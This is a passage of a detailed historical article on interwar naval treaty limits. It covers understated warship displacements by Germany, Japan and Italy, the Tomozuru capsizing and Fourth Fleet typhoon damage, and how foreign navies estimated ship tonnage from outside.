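The agreement itself set no maximum size for any ship, but it mentions the "maximum individual tonnage permitted" in each category, which suggests that both governments expected the general treaty limits to apply. Germany did not explicitly accept the 35,000-ton limit until July 1937, in a second agreement with Britain, a year after it had begun the Bismarck and the Tirpitz.

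Germany could have declared the Scharnhorst's true weight of 31,300 tons without exceeding the 35,000-ton limit on individual ships. But the false figure made the ship look like an answer to the French Dunkerque, a 26,500-ton battleship that Raeder said his designers had taken as their model. It also used up less of Germany's tonnage allowance.

Germany had more need to lie about the displacement of the Admiral Hipper class. Its heavy-cruiser allowance, set as a share of British tonnage, was 51,380 tons, enough for five ships of 10,000 tons. Germany began five, but at about 14,000 tons each they would have come to 70,000 tons, 36 per cent more than the allowance. The first ship entered service on 29 April 1939, the day after Hitler renounced the naval agreements with Britain.

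### Raeder's defence

Raeder did not dispute that Germany had sent London false figures for its battleships. He said the navy had reported the displacement and draught of the original designs, and that the ships grew afterwards as it added internal bulkheads to make them harder to sink. German designers had not built a heavy warship for years, so the orders changed often. Wilhelm Süchting, a former director of the shipyard Blohm & Voss, gave the same account in an affidavit, which is in the trial record on Project Gutenberg.

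The draught declared for the Bismarck does not match its declared tonnage very well. If the navy had worked backwards from the real ship, as it did for the H class, hiding 6,700 tons should have taken about 1.05 metres off the draught. The declared draught was only 0.79 metres less than the real one. A figure left over from an earlier design would explain the mismatch.

But the explanation cannot cover the whole case. By February 1938 the navy knew that both classes were about 20 per cent over, and neither ship named in the file had yet entered service. The 1936 treaty required its signatories to report important changes every January. Germany's 1937 agreement probably had the same rule, since it followed the treaty closely and even numbered its main articles the same way. The H ships count more heavily against Raeder, because the navy had not begun building them when it was choosing among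 three false displacements, and the true figure was listed in the next column.

The British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, asked Raeder why he had not told Britain about the extra weight if it was defensive. "I cannot tell you that today," Raeder answered. Maxwell-Fyfe pointed to a sentence in the file in which an office in the naval command advised against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan would soon announce, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. Raeder replied that the sentence concerned future ships. He was probably right, since it comes after the figures for the H class, but it is still the clearest statement of motive in the German evidence.

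His lawyer argued that the matter was resolved in June 1938, when the limit rose to 45,000 tons. The Bismarck was under the new limit, so Germany could have corrected the figure with little consequence, but it continued to describe the ship as 35,000 tons. The tribunal was not persuaded and found, in a judgment quoted by the history website PHDN, that Germany had "falsified by 20 percent" the displacement of its capital ships.

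Raeder also claimed that Germany had stayed within its total allowance until the war. This depends on which British total one uses:

| Basis | German capital ships (tons) | Allowance (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared weights, Admiralty's calculation | 152,000 | 166,163 |
| Real weights, Admiralty's calculation | 180,000 | 166,163 |
| Real weights, Raeder's calculation | 180,000 | 183,750 |

Raeder's allowance is 35 per cent of the 525,000 tons in the Washington treaty. The Admiralty based its figure on the smaller fleet that Britain would have after the scrapping agreed in 1930. Raeder's claim is defensible because, after 1936, the allowance depended on the fleet Britain actually had, and would grow as British rearmament added new battleships. His total includes the four battleships at the weights in the secret file, which shows that the German navy counted its ships in real tons.

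### What the extra tons bought

Much of the Mogami's extra weight went into making it faster. The American Brooklyn class had the same number of guns of nearly the same calibre, a slightly thicker armour belt and a standard displacement of about 9,700 tons, 1,300 tons less than the Mogami's. The Mogami had 152,000 horsepower and a speed of 37 knots, compared with 100,000 horsepower and 32.5 knots for the Brooklyns. At 34 to 50 pounds per horsepower, the additional machinery would weigh about 800 to 1,150 tons. Japan also fitted twelve torpedo tubes, while the Brooklyns had none.

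Italy used its excess tonnage for armour, but gained less from it. The Zara's belt was 5.9 inches thick and the French Algérie's was 4.3 inches, and both ships had eight 8-inch guns. On a belt 12 feet deep and 250 feet long on each side, the extra 1.6 inches would weigh about 175 tons, but the Zara was roughly 1,500 tons heavier than the Algérie. Thicker armour elsewhere and an extra knot of speed account for some of the rest, but the French seem to have got more protection from each ton.

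The Admiral Hipper is a stronger example of extra tonnage that gave little advantage. It was about 4,000 tons heavier than the Algérie but had the same number of 8-inch guns, was only about a knot faster, and had a thinner armor belt, at a little over 3 inches.

Raeder and Süchting said the extra weight in the German battleships went into armour and closely spaced bulkheads. Süchting stressed that it was "not meant to increase the offensive power of the ship". This distinction is weak, because a warship that survives more hits can keep firing for longer. A 35,000-ton battleship might have about 13,000 tons of armour. The Bismarck's extra 6,700 tons equalled about half that weight, and its designers could use it for protection or anything else. They also gave the ship 15-inch guns, although Raeder had earlier considered 14-inch ones to match the British.

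### Whether every navy cheated

People who argue that all the powers cheated usually cite the last treaty battleships, practically all of which came out overweight, according to a comment on Naval Gazing. The British King George V weighed about 36,700 tons when new and the American North Carolina about 36,600, each roughly 5 per cent more than its design figure of 35,000 tons. Some published figures for the British class reach 39,000 tons, but those include equipment added during the war.

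Neither ship broke a limit in force when it was finished, because the 35,000-ton limit ended in June 1938 and Britain and the United States completed these ships in 1940 and 1941. The 1936 treaty also let a country at war suspend its obligations, though this did not cover the United States, which was still at peace. The United States kept calling the North Carolina a 35,000-ton ship, so Americans were not always exact about tonnage either. But adding anti-aircraft guns after a limit has lapsed is different from concealing 6,000 tons while the limit applies.

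The better test is the weight of ships completed while the limits were in force. The Nelson, the Kent and the first eight American treaty cruisers all weighed less than the treaties allowed. If cheating had been normal, the American navy would not have left about 900 tons unused on each of those eight cruisers.

The United States and Britain also stretched the definition, the former for the Lexington and Saratoga and the latter over the protective water in the Nelson. On a stricter reading, those ships weighed about 9 per cent more than declared, a larger excess than the Trento's and not far short of the Deutschlands'. A critic could fairly say that these navies were also looking for extra tons. But each could justify its figure by a reading of the treaty, while no reading of the definition gives 26,000 tons for the Scharnhorst or 8,500 for the Mogami.

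### The effect on the naval balance

The understatement made the most difference in cruisers. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan 208,850 tons of them, or 65 per cent of the American total. The excess on its twelve heavy cruisers and four Mogamis was about 24,000 or 25,000 tons. If Japan filled the rest of its allowance honestly, its real share was about 72 per cent. By this rough measure, Japan exceeded the 70 per cent its negotiators had requested for heavy cruisers without success. The first American cruisers were also 7,100 tons under their limit, which raised Japan's relative share further.

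Most of the undeclared tonnage went into stronger ships rather than more ships. A cruiser 14 per cent over the limit could still be in only one place at a time, and could still be sunk by a single torpedo salvo. The Mogami class is the exception, because Japan's allowance would have covered about one ship fewer if the class had been counted at its true weight.

In capital ships the effect was smaller and came late. Germany's declared tonnage, built and under construction, was 32 per cent of the British total permitted for the end of 1936, and its real tonnage was 38 per cent. That exceeded the agreed ratio but was far short of equality, and the Bismarck and Tirpitz, which accounted for almost half the hidden weight, were not ready until 1940 and 1941. By then Britain was completing five new battleships. The Littorios also entered service only in 1940. A ship such as the Bismarck was more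 dangerous than a real 35,000-ton battleship would have been, but Britain still had more capital ships.

Hall argues that the treaty system broke down because it did not cover every naval power or every kind of weapon. The tonnages support this explanation. Japan's largest departure from the old limits was the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Japan laid it down in November 1937, when no treaty limited its size or required Japan to declare it.

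## The Tomozuru capsizing and the Fourth Fleet Incident

In the early 1930s, Japanese constructors put more guns and torpedo tubes on some ships than the hulls could safely carry. On 12 March 1934 the torpedo boat Tomozuru, less than three weeks in service, capsized and 100 men died. Eighteen months later a typhoon tore the bows off two destroyers. The navy spent more than four years rebuilding its ships, and many were heavier and slower afterward, with fewer weapons.

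### Why weight high in a ship is dangerous

A ship's weight pulls down through its centre of gravity, while the water pushes up through the centre of the hull's underwater volume. When the ship heels, more of its low side goes under, so the upward push moves toward that side and tends to turn the ship upright again. At small angles, the strength of this effect depends on the metacentric height, which yards measured with the inclining test:

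righting lever = metacentric height × sine of the angle of heel

The righting lever is the horizontal distance between the ship's weight, acting downward, and its buoyancy, acting upward. The metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to a point called the metacentre, whose position depends on the shape of the hull. Weight added high in the ship raises the centre of gravity toward the metacentre and shortens the lever. A ship with a small metacentric height heels easily and comes back slowly, and sailors call such a ship tender.

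The formula works only up to about 10 degrees. At larger angles the lever reaches a maximum and then shrinks to zero, and a ship that rolls past the angle where it reaches zero capsizes.

Suppose a 600-ton boat has its centre of gravity 3 metres above the keel and its metacentre at 3.7 metres. The navy adds 30 tons of guns 7 metres above the keel. To get back to 600 tons, the designers then remove 30 tons of hull and engine weight 1 metre above the keel. In the table, the metacentre is assumed to stay at 3.7 metres.

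| | Displacement (tons) | Centre of gravity above keel (metres) | Metacentric height (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 600 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| With the guns added | 630 | 3.19 | 0.51 |
| With the hull and engines lightened as well | 600 | 3.30 | 0.40 |

The boat in the last row displaces as much as the original, but its metacentric height is 43 per cent lower. Standard displacement did not reflect this change because a ton counted the same wherever it was in the ship. Weight low in the hull helps keep a ship upright, but solid ballast placed there counted toward the limit, while fuel oil did not.

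A wider hull also helps. For a given length and draught, the metacentre's height above the centre of the underwater volume increases roughly with the square of the beam.

### A destroyer's guns on 527 tons

In 1931 the Japanese naval command wanted new destroyers of 1,400 and 1,000 tons. According to *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents, the navy dropped the smaller type because it would have counted toward the national tonnage ceiling. It instead built the Chidori-class torpedo boats to fit the treaty's exemption for ships of up to 600 tons. The twenty boats planned would have totaled 10,540 tons at the published figure of 527 tons each. That was about a tenth of Japan's destroyer allowance, but none of it would have counted against the allowance.

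The command wanted a speed of 30 knots, three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, which was about half the armament of a Fubuki-class destroyer on less than a third of the displacement. Weapons made up 22.7 per cent of the boat's weight, and the guns were in the same kind of turret that destroyers used. A press report in Papers Past gave the class 7,000 horsepower and 26 knots, but the boats had 11,000 horsepower and were about 4 knots faster.

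The yard at Maizuru should have tracked the weight of the first boat, the Chidori, throughout construction, but it weighed the boat only after the launch in April 1933. The boat was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high, the same rise as in the last row of the table. Other accounts give the excess weight as about 90 tons. An extra 30 tons would bring the boat to 557 tons, still within the exemption, but an extra 90 would bring it to 617 tons, which is over the limit.

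The yard warned headquarters, which decided to wait for the trials. That autumn the Chidori rolled more than 30 degrees while turning at 28 knots with only 15 degrees of rudder, and the navy cancelled the sharper turns. It then added bulges to the sides of the hull, widening it from 7.4 to 8.1 metres. With these the Chidori rolled only 20 degrees in a turn at 35 degrees of rudder. The navy also tested the boat in a wind of 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, and accepted it in November. The Tomozuru received the same bulges and entered service on 24 February 1934.

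### The night of 12 March 1934

The Tomozuru left the Sasebo area at 1 a.m. to practise torpedo attacks on the cruiser Tatsuta. The weather worsened, and at 3:25 the ships broke off the exercise. On the way back the rolling threw the Tomozuru's radio off its desk, so the crew signalled by lamp. The light went out at 4:12. Searchers found the boat floating upside down early that afternoon.

The Tatsuta towed the Tomozuru to Sasebo, where rescuers heard hammering inside the hull. According to the United Press Association's *Grief in Japan*, they made a hole to pass in milk, and divers brought out three men, two with broken arms. In all, 13 of the 113 men aboard survived.

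The conditions were rough but not exceptional. *Pure loss of stability in stern quartering waves* (Umeda, Osugi and colleagues, 2019) gives waves of 3 to 4 metres and a wind of 15 to 20 metres per second, so the wind may have been little stronger than in the Chidori's trial. The Tomozuru was running at about 14 knots with the waves behind and to one side. It had a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity.

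The dimensions that Umeda and colleagues give for the boat at the time of the accident imply a displacement of about 730 tons, close to the listed full-load figure of 737 tons, which included about 150 tons of oil. If the boat weighed that much while low on fuel, it was probably more than 30 tons overweight, and may well have been too heavy for the exemption the navy had designed it to use.

### What the inquiry found

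A commission under Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura reported on 2 April, three weeks after the accident. It found that the heavy armament had raised the centre of gravity too far and that the righting lever was too small. The bulges contributed to the problem. They widened the boat at the waterline and gave it a metacentric height of 0.70 metres, which the navy had considered enough, but the boat lost much of this benefit when it rolled far enough to lift one bulge out of the water. According to the Failure Knowledge Database, the righting lever vanished at a roll of less than 50 degrees.

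The Chidori passed its second trial because a turn in fairly calm water tested it only at moderate angles, where the bulges worked. The Tomozuru could still capsize because the boats had little stability left beyond those angles, which the trials could not show.

Researchers disagree about how the waves affected the boat. According to the database, they came at almost the same frequency as the boat's natural roll, so each one made the roll larger. That does not fit the 2019 study, which simulated waves 80 metres long. Those waves would have passed the moving boat about every 12 seconds, while its natural roll took just under 8 seconds.

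After the war, naval architects came to believe that the Tomozuru capsized because it lost its righting lever on a wave crest. Umeda and colleagues tested this and found a different cause. In their simulation, the boat swung sharply to starboard and capsized to port, as the 1934 report had described. When they removed the effect of the swing on the roll, the boat stayed upright.

A turning ship leans outward because its momentum acts at the centre of gravity while the water resists lower down, so a high centre of gravity makes the lean worse. The simulation therefore supports the commission's main criticism of the design. It also suggests that the Chidori's first trial, when that boat rolled dangerously in a turn, was a closer warning of the capsizing than it had seemed.

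The navy had received another warning from the larger destroyers ordered under the same programme. On trials the Hatsuharu heeled 38 degrees with its rudder turned only 10 degrees, and in September 1933 the navy ordered bulges for that class too. But officers had assumed that a modern warship would not capsize, however bad the weather.

### The typhoon of September 1935

The Fourth Fleet was a temporary force that played the enemy in the navy's 1935 exercises. On 26 September it ran into a typhoon about 250 miles east of the Sanriku coast, in northern Japan. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, writes that every ship in the storm suffered some damage. These were among the worst cases:

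| Ship | Damage |
|---|---|
| Destroyers Hatsuyuki and Yugiri | Bows broke off |
| Destroyer Mutsuki | Bridge smashed |
| Aircraft carrier Hosho | Flight deck crushed; crew lost control of the ship |
| Aircraft carrier Ryujo | Front of the bridge crushed |
| Submarine depot ship Taigei | Rolled more than 50 degrees and took in water |
| Cruiser Mogami | Existing wrinkles in the welded bow grew larger |
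| Cruiser Myoko | Rivets loosened amidships |

The death toll is usually given as 54. The navy kept the damage secret, along with its records of the weather.

### Why the bows broke

The Hatsuyuki and Yugiri belonged to the Fubuki class. When wave crests lifted both ends of such a ship and left a trough under the middle, the hull sagged, which compressed the deck lengthwise and buckled its thin plates. As the ship pitched repeatedly, the buckled plates cracked, until the bow broke off.

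Naval architects of the time calculated a hull's strength for a wave as long as the ship, with a height one-twentieth of its length. For a Fubuki, about 115 metres long at the waterline, that meant a wave less than 6 metres high. In the typhoon, the cruiser Nachi recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, so their height was about one-tenth of their length. Investigators calculated that waves this steep increased the stress on a Fubuki by 45 per cent amidships and by 69 per cent toward the bow.

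The forward part was vulnerable because designers had saved weight there. A hull bends most in the middle, so stress normally falls toward the ends. On the Fubukis, the lengthwise stiffening near the ends was so light that stress there was about as high as amidships. The ships were also more than 200 tons over their design weight, which increased the load on the structure.

Kobayashi says that waves with a ratio of about ten were fairly common near Japan, but the investigators' averages do not quite support this. They expected winds of 40 metres per second about ten times a year, with waves 180 metres long and 11 to 14 metres high, a ratio of 13 to 16. These waves were still steeper than the standard one, and a navy training in the western Pacific could expect to meet them.

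The navy had also received a specific warning in July 1935, when another Fubuki-class destroyer, the Murakumo, developed the same wrinkles after steaming fast in a heavy swell. The officer who examined the ship concluded that its hull was seriously weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class to the exercises. His superior refused, fearing that the problem would look like a blunder by the authorities, and the navy strengthened only the Murakumo.

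The investigators found that welded hulls were often weaker than expected, although welding was not the direct cause of the damage. Kobayashi says shipbuilders had overused a technique they did not yet understand well. The navy went back to rivets for joints critical to a hull's strength. American officers had similar doubts. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding versus riveting new construction* (1937) credits the treaties with much of welding's spread and suggests reconsidering the use of welding now that the treaties were ending, since welded joints lacked the long record of riveted ones.

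### The cost of rebuilding

The four Chidoris lost their 5-inch turrets and half their torpedo tubes. They received lighter 4.7-inch guns, a lower bridge and, according to Navypedia, 98 tons of solid ballast. The changes removed more than 60 tons of armament, about half the original total. On the Hatsuharu class the navy removed three of the nine torpedo tubes, moved a gun from a raised forward position to the main deck aft, and shortened the funnels. It also fitted a system that let sea water into the fuel tanks as the ships burned their oil.

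After the typhoon, the yards began a second round of work to strengthen hulls. On most of the small ships, workers stripped off nearly all the plating and decks. They separated the bridge from the hull and propped it on logs while they reinforced the structure underneath. The Fubukis also received ballast and smaller bridges, and carried fewer shells and spare torpedoes.

These are the changes for three of the classes, in long tons:

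| Class | Displacement before | Displacement after | Increase | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidori torpedo boats | 535, standard | 600, standard | 12% | 30 to 28 |
| Fubuki destroyers | 1,750, standard | 2,050, standard | 17% | 35 to 34 |
| No. 1 submarine chasers | 280, on trials | 377, on trials | 35% | 24 to 21 |

The rebuilt Chidoris are listed at 600 tons, exactly the limit for exemption. If the boats already exceeded that limit when they capsized or passed their trials, the ballast probably took them further over it.

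An extra 300 tons on each of the 23 surviving Fubukis added up to 6,900 tons, or 6.5 per cent of Japan's destroyer ceiling. It also put each ship 200 tons over the treaty's maximum for a destroyer, which made it a cruiser by the treaty's definition. Kobayashi says most of the strengthening was finished by the end of 1936, when the treaty expired, so some of these ships probably served above the limit while it still applied.

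The yards finished the work at the end of 1938, and it seems to have been effective. After the war the US Naval Technical Mission to Japan, which inspected the defeated navy's equipment and records, described the ships of the 1941 fleet as "of good design and rugged construction".

### The treaties and the naval staff

Both Japanese accounts partly blame the treaties, arguing that the limits on Japan's tonnage forced it to mount many guns on each ship, which made the ships weaker and less stable.

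This is a reasonable explanation for the Tomozuru. Without the exemption, the navy would have had little reason to choose 600 tons for a boat with a destroyer's guns. After the accident, the navy cancelled the remaining sixteen Chidoris and designed the Otori class to replace them. The new boats had three 4.7-inch guns, three torpedo tubes and a speed of 30.5 knots. Their displacement of 840 tons gives some indication of how much a seaworthy boat of this kind had to weigh.

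But the treaty did not require anyone to put three 5-inch guns on the smaller hull. The rebuilt Chidoris served through the war with lighter weapons, so a useful boat of about 600 tons was possible. The Failure Knowledge Database blames the capsizing on those in the navy who demanded the armament and the constructors who agreed to it. The constructors sometimes wanted more weapons than the staff did. The navy had asked for six torpedo tubes on the Hatsuharu class, and the designer insisted on nine.

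The treaties explain much less about the Fourth Fleet Incident. Kobayashi traces the weak hulls to the Washington limits on total tonnage, but those limits did not cover destroyers. Before the 1930 treaty was signed, Japan had ordered the Fubukis under its 1923 budget and laid down both of the ships that later lost their bows. It could have made them several hundred tons heavier without breaking any limit. The Washington treaty did influence the design indirectly. It left Japan with fewer battleships than its rivals, so the navy wanted each of its smaller ships to be exceptionally powerful, but Japan itself chose to build them with light hulls.

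Other accidents also suggest caution about blaming the treaties. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934) reported that the Japanese destroyer Sawarabi had sunk in the Formosa Strait in December 1932, drowning 104 men. That ship dated from the early 1920s, before any treaty limited destroyers. In December 1944 three American destroyers capsized in a typhoon with their fuel tanks nearly empty. Two of them, the Hull and Monaghan, belonged to the Farragut class, which was below the treaty's tonnage limit but still became dangerous without the weight of oil low in the hull.

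## Estimating a foreign warship's displacement from outside

Foreign governments could not board a suspect warship, such as a rebuilt Japanese destroyer, to find out what it weighed. They had to estimate its displacement from the size of its hull, or from its guns, armour and engines. These methods could reveal a large understatement, but they were seldom accurate enough to prove one.

### From dimensions to tons

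With measurements in feet, the formula that links a ship's dimensions to its weight becomes:

displacement in long tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

Dividing by 35 converts cubic feet of sea water into long tons. Johnson (1913), in *Measurement of Vessels for the Panama Canal*, gives typical values for the block coefficient, the share of the box that the underwater hull fills:

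| Type | British navy | American navy |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Cruisers | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Destroyers | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.44 |

Fast ships have finer hulls and lower coefficients. A slow freight steamer reaches about 0.8.

A cruiser 600 feet long and 62 feet wide, with a draught of 20 feet, fits in a box of 744,000 cubic feet. If its block coefficient is 0.5, the hull fills half of that box and the ship displaces about 10,630 tons, 6 per cent over the treaty limit of 10,000. A coefficient of 0.47 would give 9,990 tons, and 0.55 would give 11,690. All these coefficients are normal for a cruiser, so an observer cannot tell from the dimensions alone whether the ship is legal.

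The displacement added by each extra foot of draught depends on the waterplane coefficient, the share of the length-by-beam rectangle that the hull fills at the waterline. If the coefficient is 0.7, each foot adds about 740 tons. A navy could hide 1,500 tons on this ship by understating the draught by 2 feet. It would have to understate the beam by nearly 9 feet to hide the same weight.

### How far out an estimate could be

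The table shows how a plausible error in each figure changes the estimate for the same cruiser. The error sizes are assumptions.

| Figure | Error | Effect on the estimate (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 feet | 90 |
| Beam | 1 foot | 170 |
| Draught | 6 inches | 370 |
| Block coefficient | 0.02 | 425 |
| Fuel and feed water aboard | 400 tons | 400 |

The last row matters because an observer sees the ship with whatever fuel and reserve feed water it carries that day, and has to subtract their weight to get standard displacement. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 720 tons or 7 per cent.

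An observer working this way would probably have missed the Italian cruiser Trento's excess of 340 tons. An excess of 1,500 tons is about twice the typical error, enough to justify suspicion but weak support for an accusation. The builder could also claim different allowances for ammunition and stores, which might account for another 300 tons.

### Where the measurements came from

Photographs were the easiest source. Suppose a picture taken from directly abeam shows a 600-foot ship as 300 millimetres long, so that each millimetre represents 2 feet. An observer who knows the full depth of the hull can measure the height of the deck above the water in the picture and subtract it from that depth to get the draught. Misreading the height by a quarter of a millimetre changes the estimated draught by 6 inches.

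Warships also visited foreign ports and naval reviews, where officers from other navies could look for the draught marks on their hulls. In August 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia, one of the Zara class, attended a review at Kiel with the British cruiser Neptune. Eger, a naval history blogger, reproduces photographs of the Gorizia from the US Navy's collection, including one taken in the Suez Canal in 1935. He thinks naval attachés in Europe probably gathered several of them from public sources.

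Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on the host country's navy, passed on official declarations, visited shipyards when invited and talked to people in the industry. Consuls in shipbuilding towns could watch a hull grow on an open slipway, and its draught after launching roughly indicated its weight at that stage. The advance notices under the 1936 treaty gave them official figures to compare with what they saw. Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the period, described both these notices and an efficient intelligence service as safeguards against panic.

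Canal authorities were a possible source of displacement figures, because they charged warships by the ton. At Panama the rate was 50 cents per ton of displacement. Johnson recommended using the ship's actual displacement on the day, which canal staff could find from its draught and a curve that every warship carried. Anyone who saw that curve and knew how much fuel was aboard could work out the standard displacement, provided that the ship's own navy, which supplied the curve, had not falsified it.

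The Suez Canal was even less useful for estimating displacement. It charged for net tonnage, a measure of enclosed space, and relied on each government to measure its own warships. In Johnson's list of 22 American warships, net tonnage ranges from 25 to 66 per cent of displacement.

The best evidence came from putting the ship in dry dock. Once the dock was drained, workers could measure the hull's width at many points and calculate its volume up to any draught, without assuming a block coefficient. The ship's draught on arrival then gave its total weight, and the main remaining uncertainty was how much fuel and water it had aboard.

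Naval constructors could also check a declared tonnage against the ship's published guns, armour and speed. They worked out what a ship with those features would weigh if they designed it themselves. If their estimate was much higher than the declared tonnage, the other navy had better designers, had built a weaker ship or had declared a false figure.

### The Gorizia at Gibraltar

The Gorizia left Kiel on 19 August 1936 and called at Tangier. On the night it sailed again, a tank of aviation fuel in the bow exploded, and the ship had to go to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for temporary repairs. Hansard (1938) dates its stay there from 26 August to 8 September.

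Opportunities like this were rare. The parliamentary answer in Hansard lists twelve foreign warships that British naval dockyards docked or repaired between 1933 and March 1938. Most were small ships or submarines, and the Gorizia was the only one from Italy, Germany or Japan.

After examining the ship in dry dock, British officials concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons. According to Eger, they also found more armour than Italy had made public, and they reported this to their superiors. He gives no figure for their estimate. The real standard displacement was about 11,700 tons. On a hull of that size an inch of draught corresponds to about 66 tons, so the Gorizia floated some 26 inches deeper than it would have at 10,000 tons. A dockyard could hardly have missed this. (Eger's own list of particulars gives 13,660 tons as standard, but that must include most of the fuel, since it is only 800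 tons below his full-load figure.)

Britain made no formal complaint, and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, did not raise the matter with Rome. The navy kept using the old description. A dispatch on the operations that led to the battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941, printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, lists the Gorizia's three sister ships as "10,000 ton cruisers". By then the phrase may have been only a label for the type.

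### Fifteen guns on 8,500 tons

Japan's Mogami class aroused suspicion because the ships carried so many weapons for their declared 8,500 tons. In an often repeated story, the head of British warship design said that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying. A 1938 report in Papers Past says that British designers had calculated that they could fit twelve 6-inch guns, eight 4-inch anti-aircraft guns and six torpedo tubes on the 9,000-ton cruisers of the Southampton class. Japan had designed the Mogamis to carry fifteen 6.1-inch guns, eight larger anti-aircraft guns and twelve tubes.

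As a rough calculation, suppose the Mogami's fifth triple turret, with its ammunition and armour, weighed 250 tons, and its heavier anti-aircraft guns and extra tubes added 100. A British designer would then expect the ship to displace about 9,350 tons at the Southampton's speed. But the Mogami's engines produced 152,000 horsepower, about twice the Southampton's 75,000. At 34 to 50 pounds per horsepower, the difference adds roughly 1,200 to 1,700 tons, which raises the estimate to about 10,500 to 11,100. The finished ships displaced about 11,000 tons, so the estimate from weapons alone would have been about 1,650 tons too low, but a designer who also knew the engine power could have come very close.

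The published dimensions were also suspicious. Warshipsresearch (2017) cites a July 1937 report in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, that gave 630 by 60 by 18 feet. At the declared 8,500 tons, those dimensions imply a block coefficient of 0.44, which is too low for a cruiser. A coefficient of 0.5 would give 9,720 tons. But if the 18-foot draft was measured with about 1,200 tons of fuel aboard, the declared figure is possible.

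Observers could also explain the Mogamis by supposing that the ships really were as light as declared, and unsafe. This was reasonable to suspect, because the Tomozuru had capsized in 1934 from carrying too much armament for its hull. The 1938 report cites a Lieutenant-Commander Edwards, who said that Japan was trying gyroscopic stabilisers to make its ships more seaworthy. It says that the new aircraft carriers Soryu and Hiryu, "each of about 10,000 tons", were getting stabilisers weighing 300 tons apiece. Each carrier actually displaced more than 15,000 tons, but the report could accept the false tonnages because it treated the crowded ships as a stability problem.

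### The Admiral Hipper and the Bismarck

Checking the declared dimensions of the German heavy cruiser Admiral Hipper would not have revealed that its declared displacement was too low. According to Warshipsresearch (2025), the German attaché reported to London a displacement of 10,000 tons, a waterline length of 195 metres, a beam of 21.3 metres and a draught of 4.7 metres. These figures imply a block coefficient of 0.51, which is normal for a cruiser. The ship actually displaced about 14,000 tons and must have floated about 1.4 metres deeper than declared.

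The Bismarck's declared figures were less consistent. In July 1936 Germany declared 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. With the ship's waterline length of about 792 feet, these imply a coefficient of 0.50, far below Johnson's values for battleships. Those values come from slower ships, but even the Bismarck's real coefficient was about 0.55. At 0.55 the declared dimensions give 38,200 tons, so an analyst could have found about half of the hidden weight, while the false draught concealed the rest.

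According to Weapons and Warfare, the British Director of Naval Construction drew a different conclusion. He took the wide beam and shallow draught as signs that Germany meant the ship mainly for fighting the Russians in the Baltic. This made sense if the stated draught was true, since the Baltic is shallow, but draught was the easiest dimension to falsify.

By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division thought the ship was probably larger than Germany admitted, with a deeper draught and bigger guns. After the launch in 1939 a British diplomat in Hamburg judged that it was "drawing a good deal more than she should". Captain Troubridge, the naval attaché in Berlin, recalled this remark when the wartime director of naval intelligence questioned him after the war. These doubts did not change the accepted figure. Weapons and Warfare says the British believed until after the war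 that the new German battleships displaced about as much as their own.

A 1941 newspaper article, held by the National Library of New Zealand, came closer. It compared the Bismarck's dimensions with those of other battleships and concluded that the ship might have displaced as much as 40,000 tons. It described the comparison as inexact because the lengths for the Bismarck and the Littorio were measured along the waterline, while those for the King George V and the Hood were measured between perpendiculars, which gives a shorter length.

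The same article dismissed a man's reported remark that the Bismarck "looked to be" about 50,000 tons. That was 20 per cent too high as a standard displacement. But a ship at sea also carries fuel, and the Bismarck displaced 50,900 tons fully loaded, so his estimate was close, perhaps by luck.

### The Yamato and the record of the estimates

Foreign analysts had almost no data on the Yamato to put into the formula. Japan had no obligation to declare the ship's details, and it built the ship in a screened dock at Kure. Western estimates generally put the new Japanese battleships at 40,000 to 45,000 tons, with 16-inch guns. The Yamato actually displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. In June 1938 the United States, Britain and France adopted a limit of 45,000 tons, which suggests that their governments did not expect a ship that large, although they also wanted a low limit to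 save money.

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Outside estimate (tons) | Actual (tons) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorizia | 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 11,700 | Correct, but no figure to compare |
| Mogami | 8,500 | Over 9,000, judging by its weapons | About 11,000 | Up to 18% too low |
| Bismarck, official British view | 35,000 | About 35,000 | 41,700 | 16% too low |
| Bismarck, press in 1941 | 35,000 | Up to 40,000 | 41,700 | At least 4% too low |
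| Yamato | None | 40,000 to 45,000 | Over 60,000 | At least 25% too low |

The figure for the Mogami is only a minimum, since the British designers were working out what their own ships could carry. Even so, the estimates of standard displacement in the table are all too low. Analysts tended to start from the declared tonnage, or from what their own designers could build, and revised that figure only as much as the evidence required. As with the Yamato, they could underestimate a ship even when there was no false declaration.

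### Why suspicion seldom became a complaint

A government that complained about a foreign warship's displacement had to explain how it knew, which might expose a shipyard informant or embarrass an attaché who depended on his hosts' goodwill. Britain would have had to admit that its Gibraltar dockyard had inspected a damaged ship that came in for help. The accused government could then deny the charge, and the treaties provided no inspector to settle the matter and no penalty for a violation.

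The practical response to an oversized foreign warship was to build a larger one, which cost money. In August 1936 Winston Churchill, then out of office, put the price of a new British battleship at £7 million, or £200 a ton for a 35,000-ton ship. At that rate, adding the Bismarck's extra 6,700 tons to each of the five King George V-class battleships would have cost about £6.7 million, almost the price of a sixth ship. The British and American governments had also interpreted the rules generously for the Nelson and the Lexington, so they risked awkward questions in return if they challenged another navy's figures.

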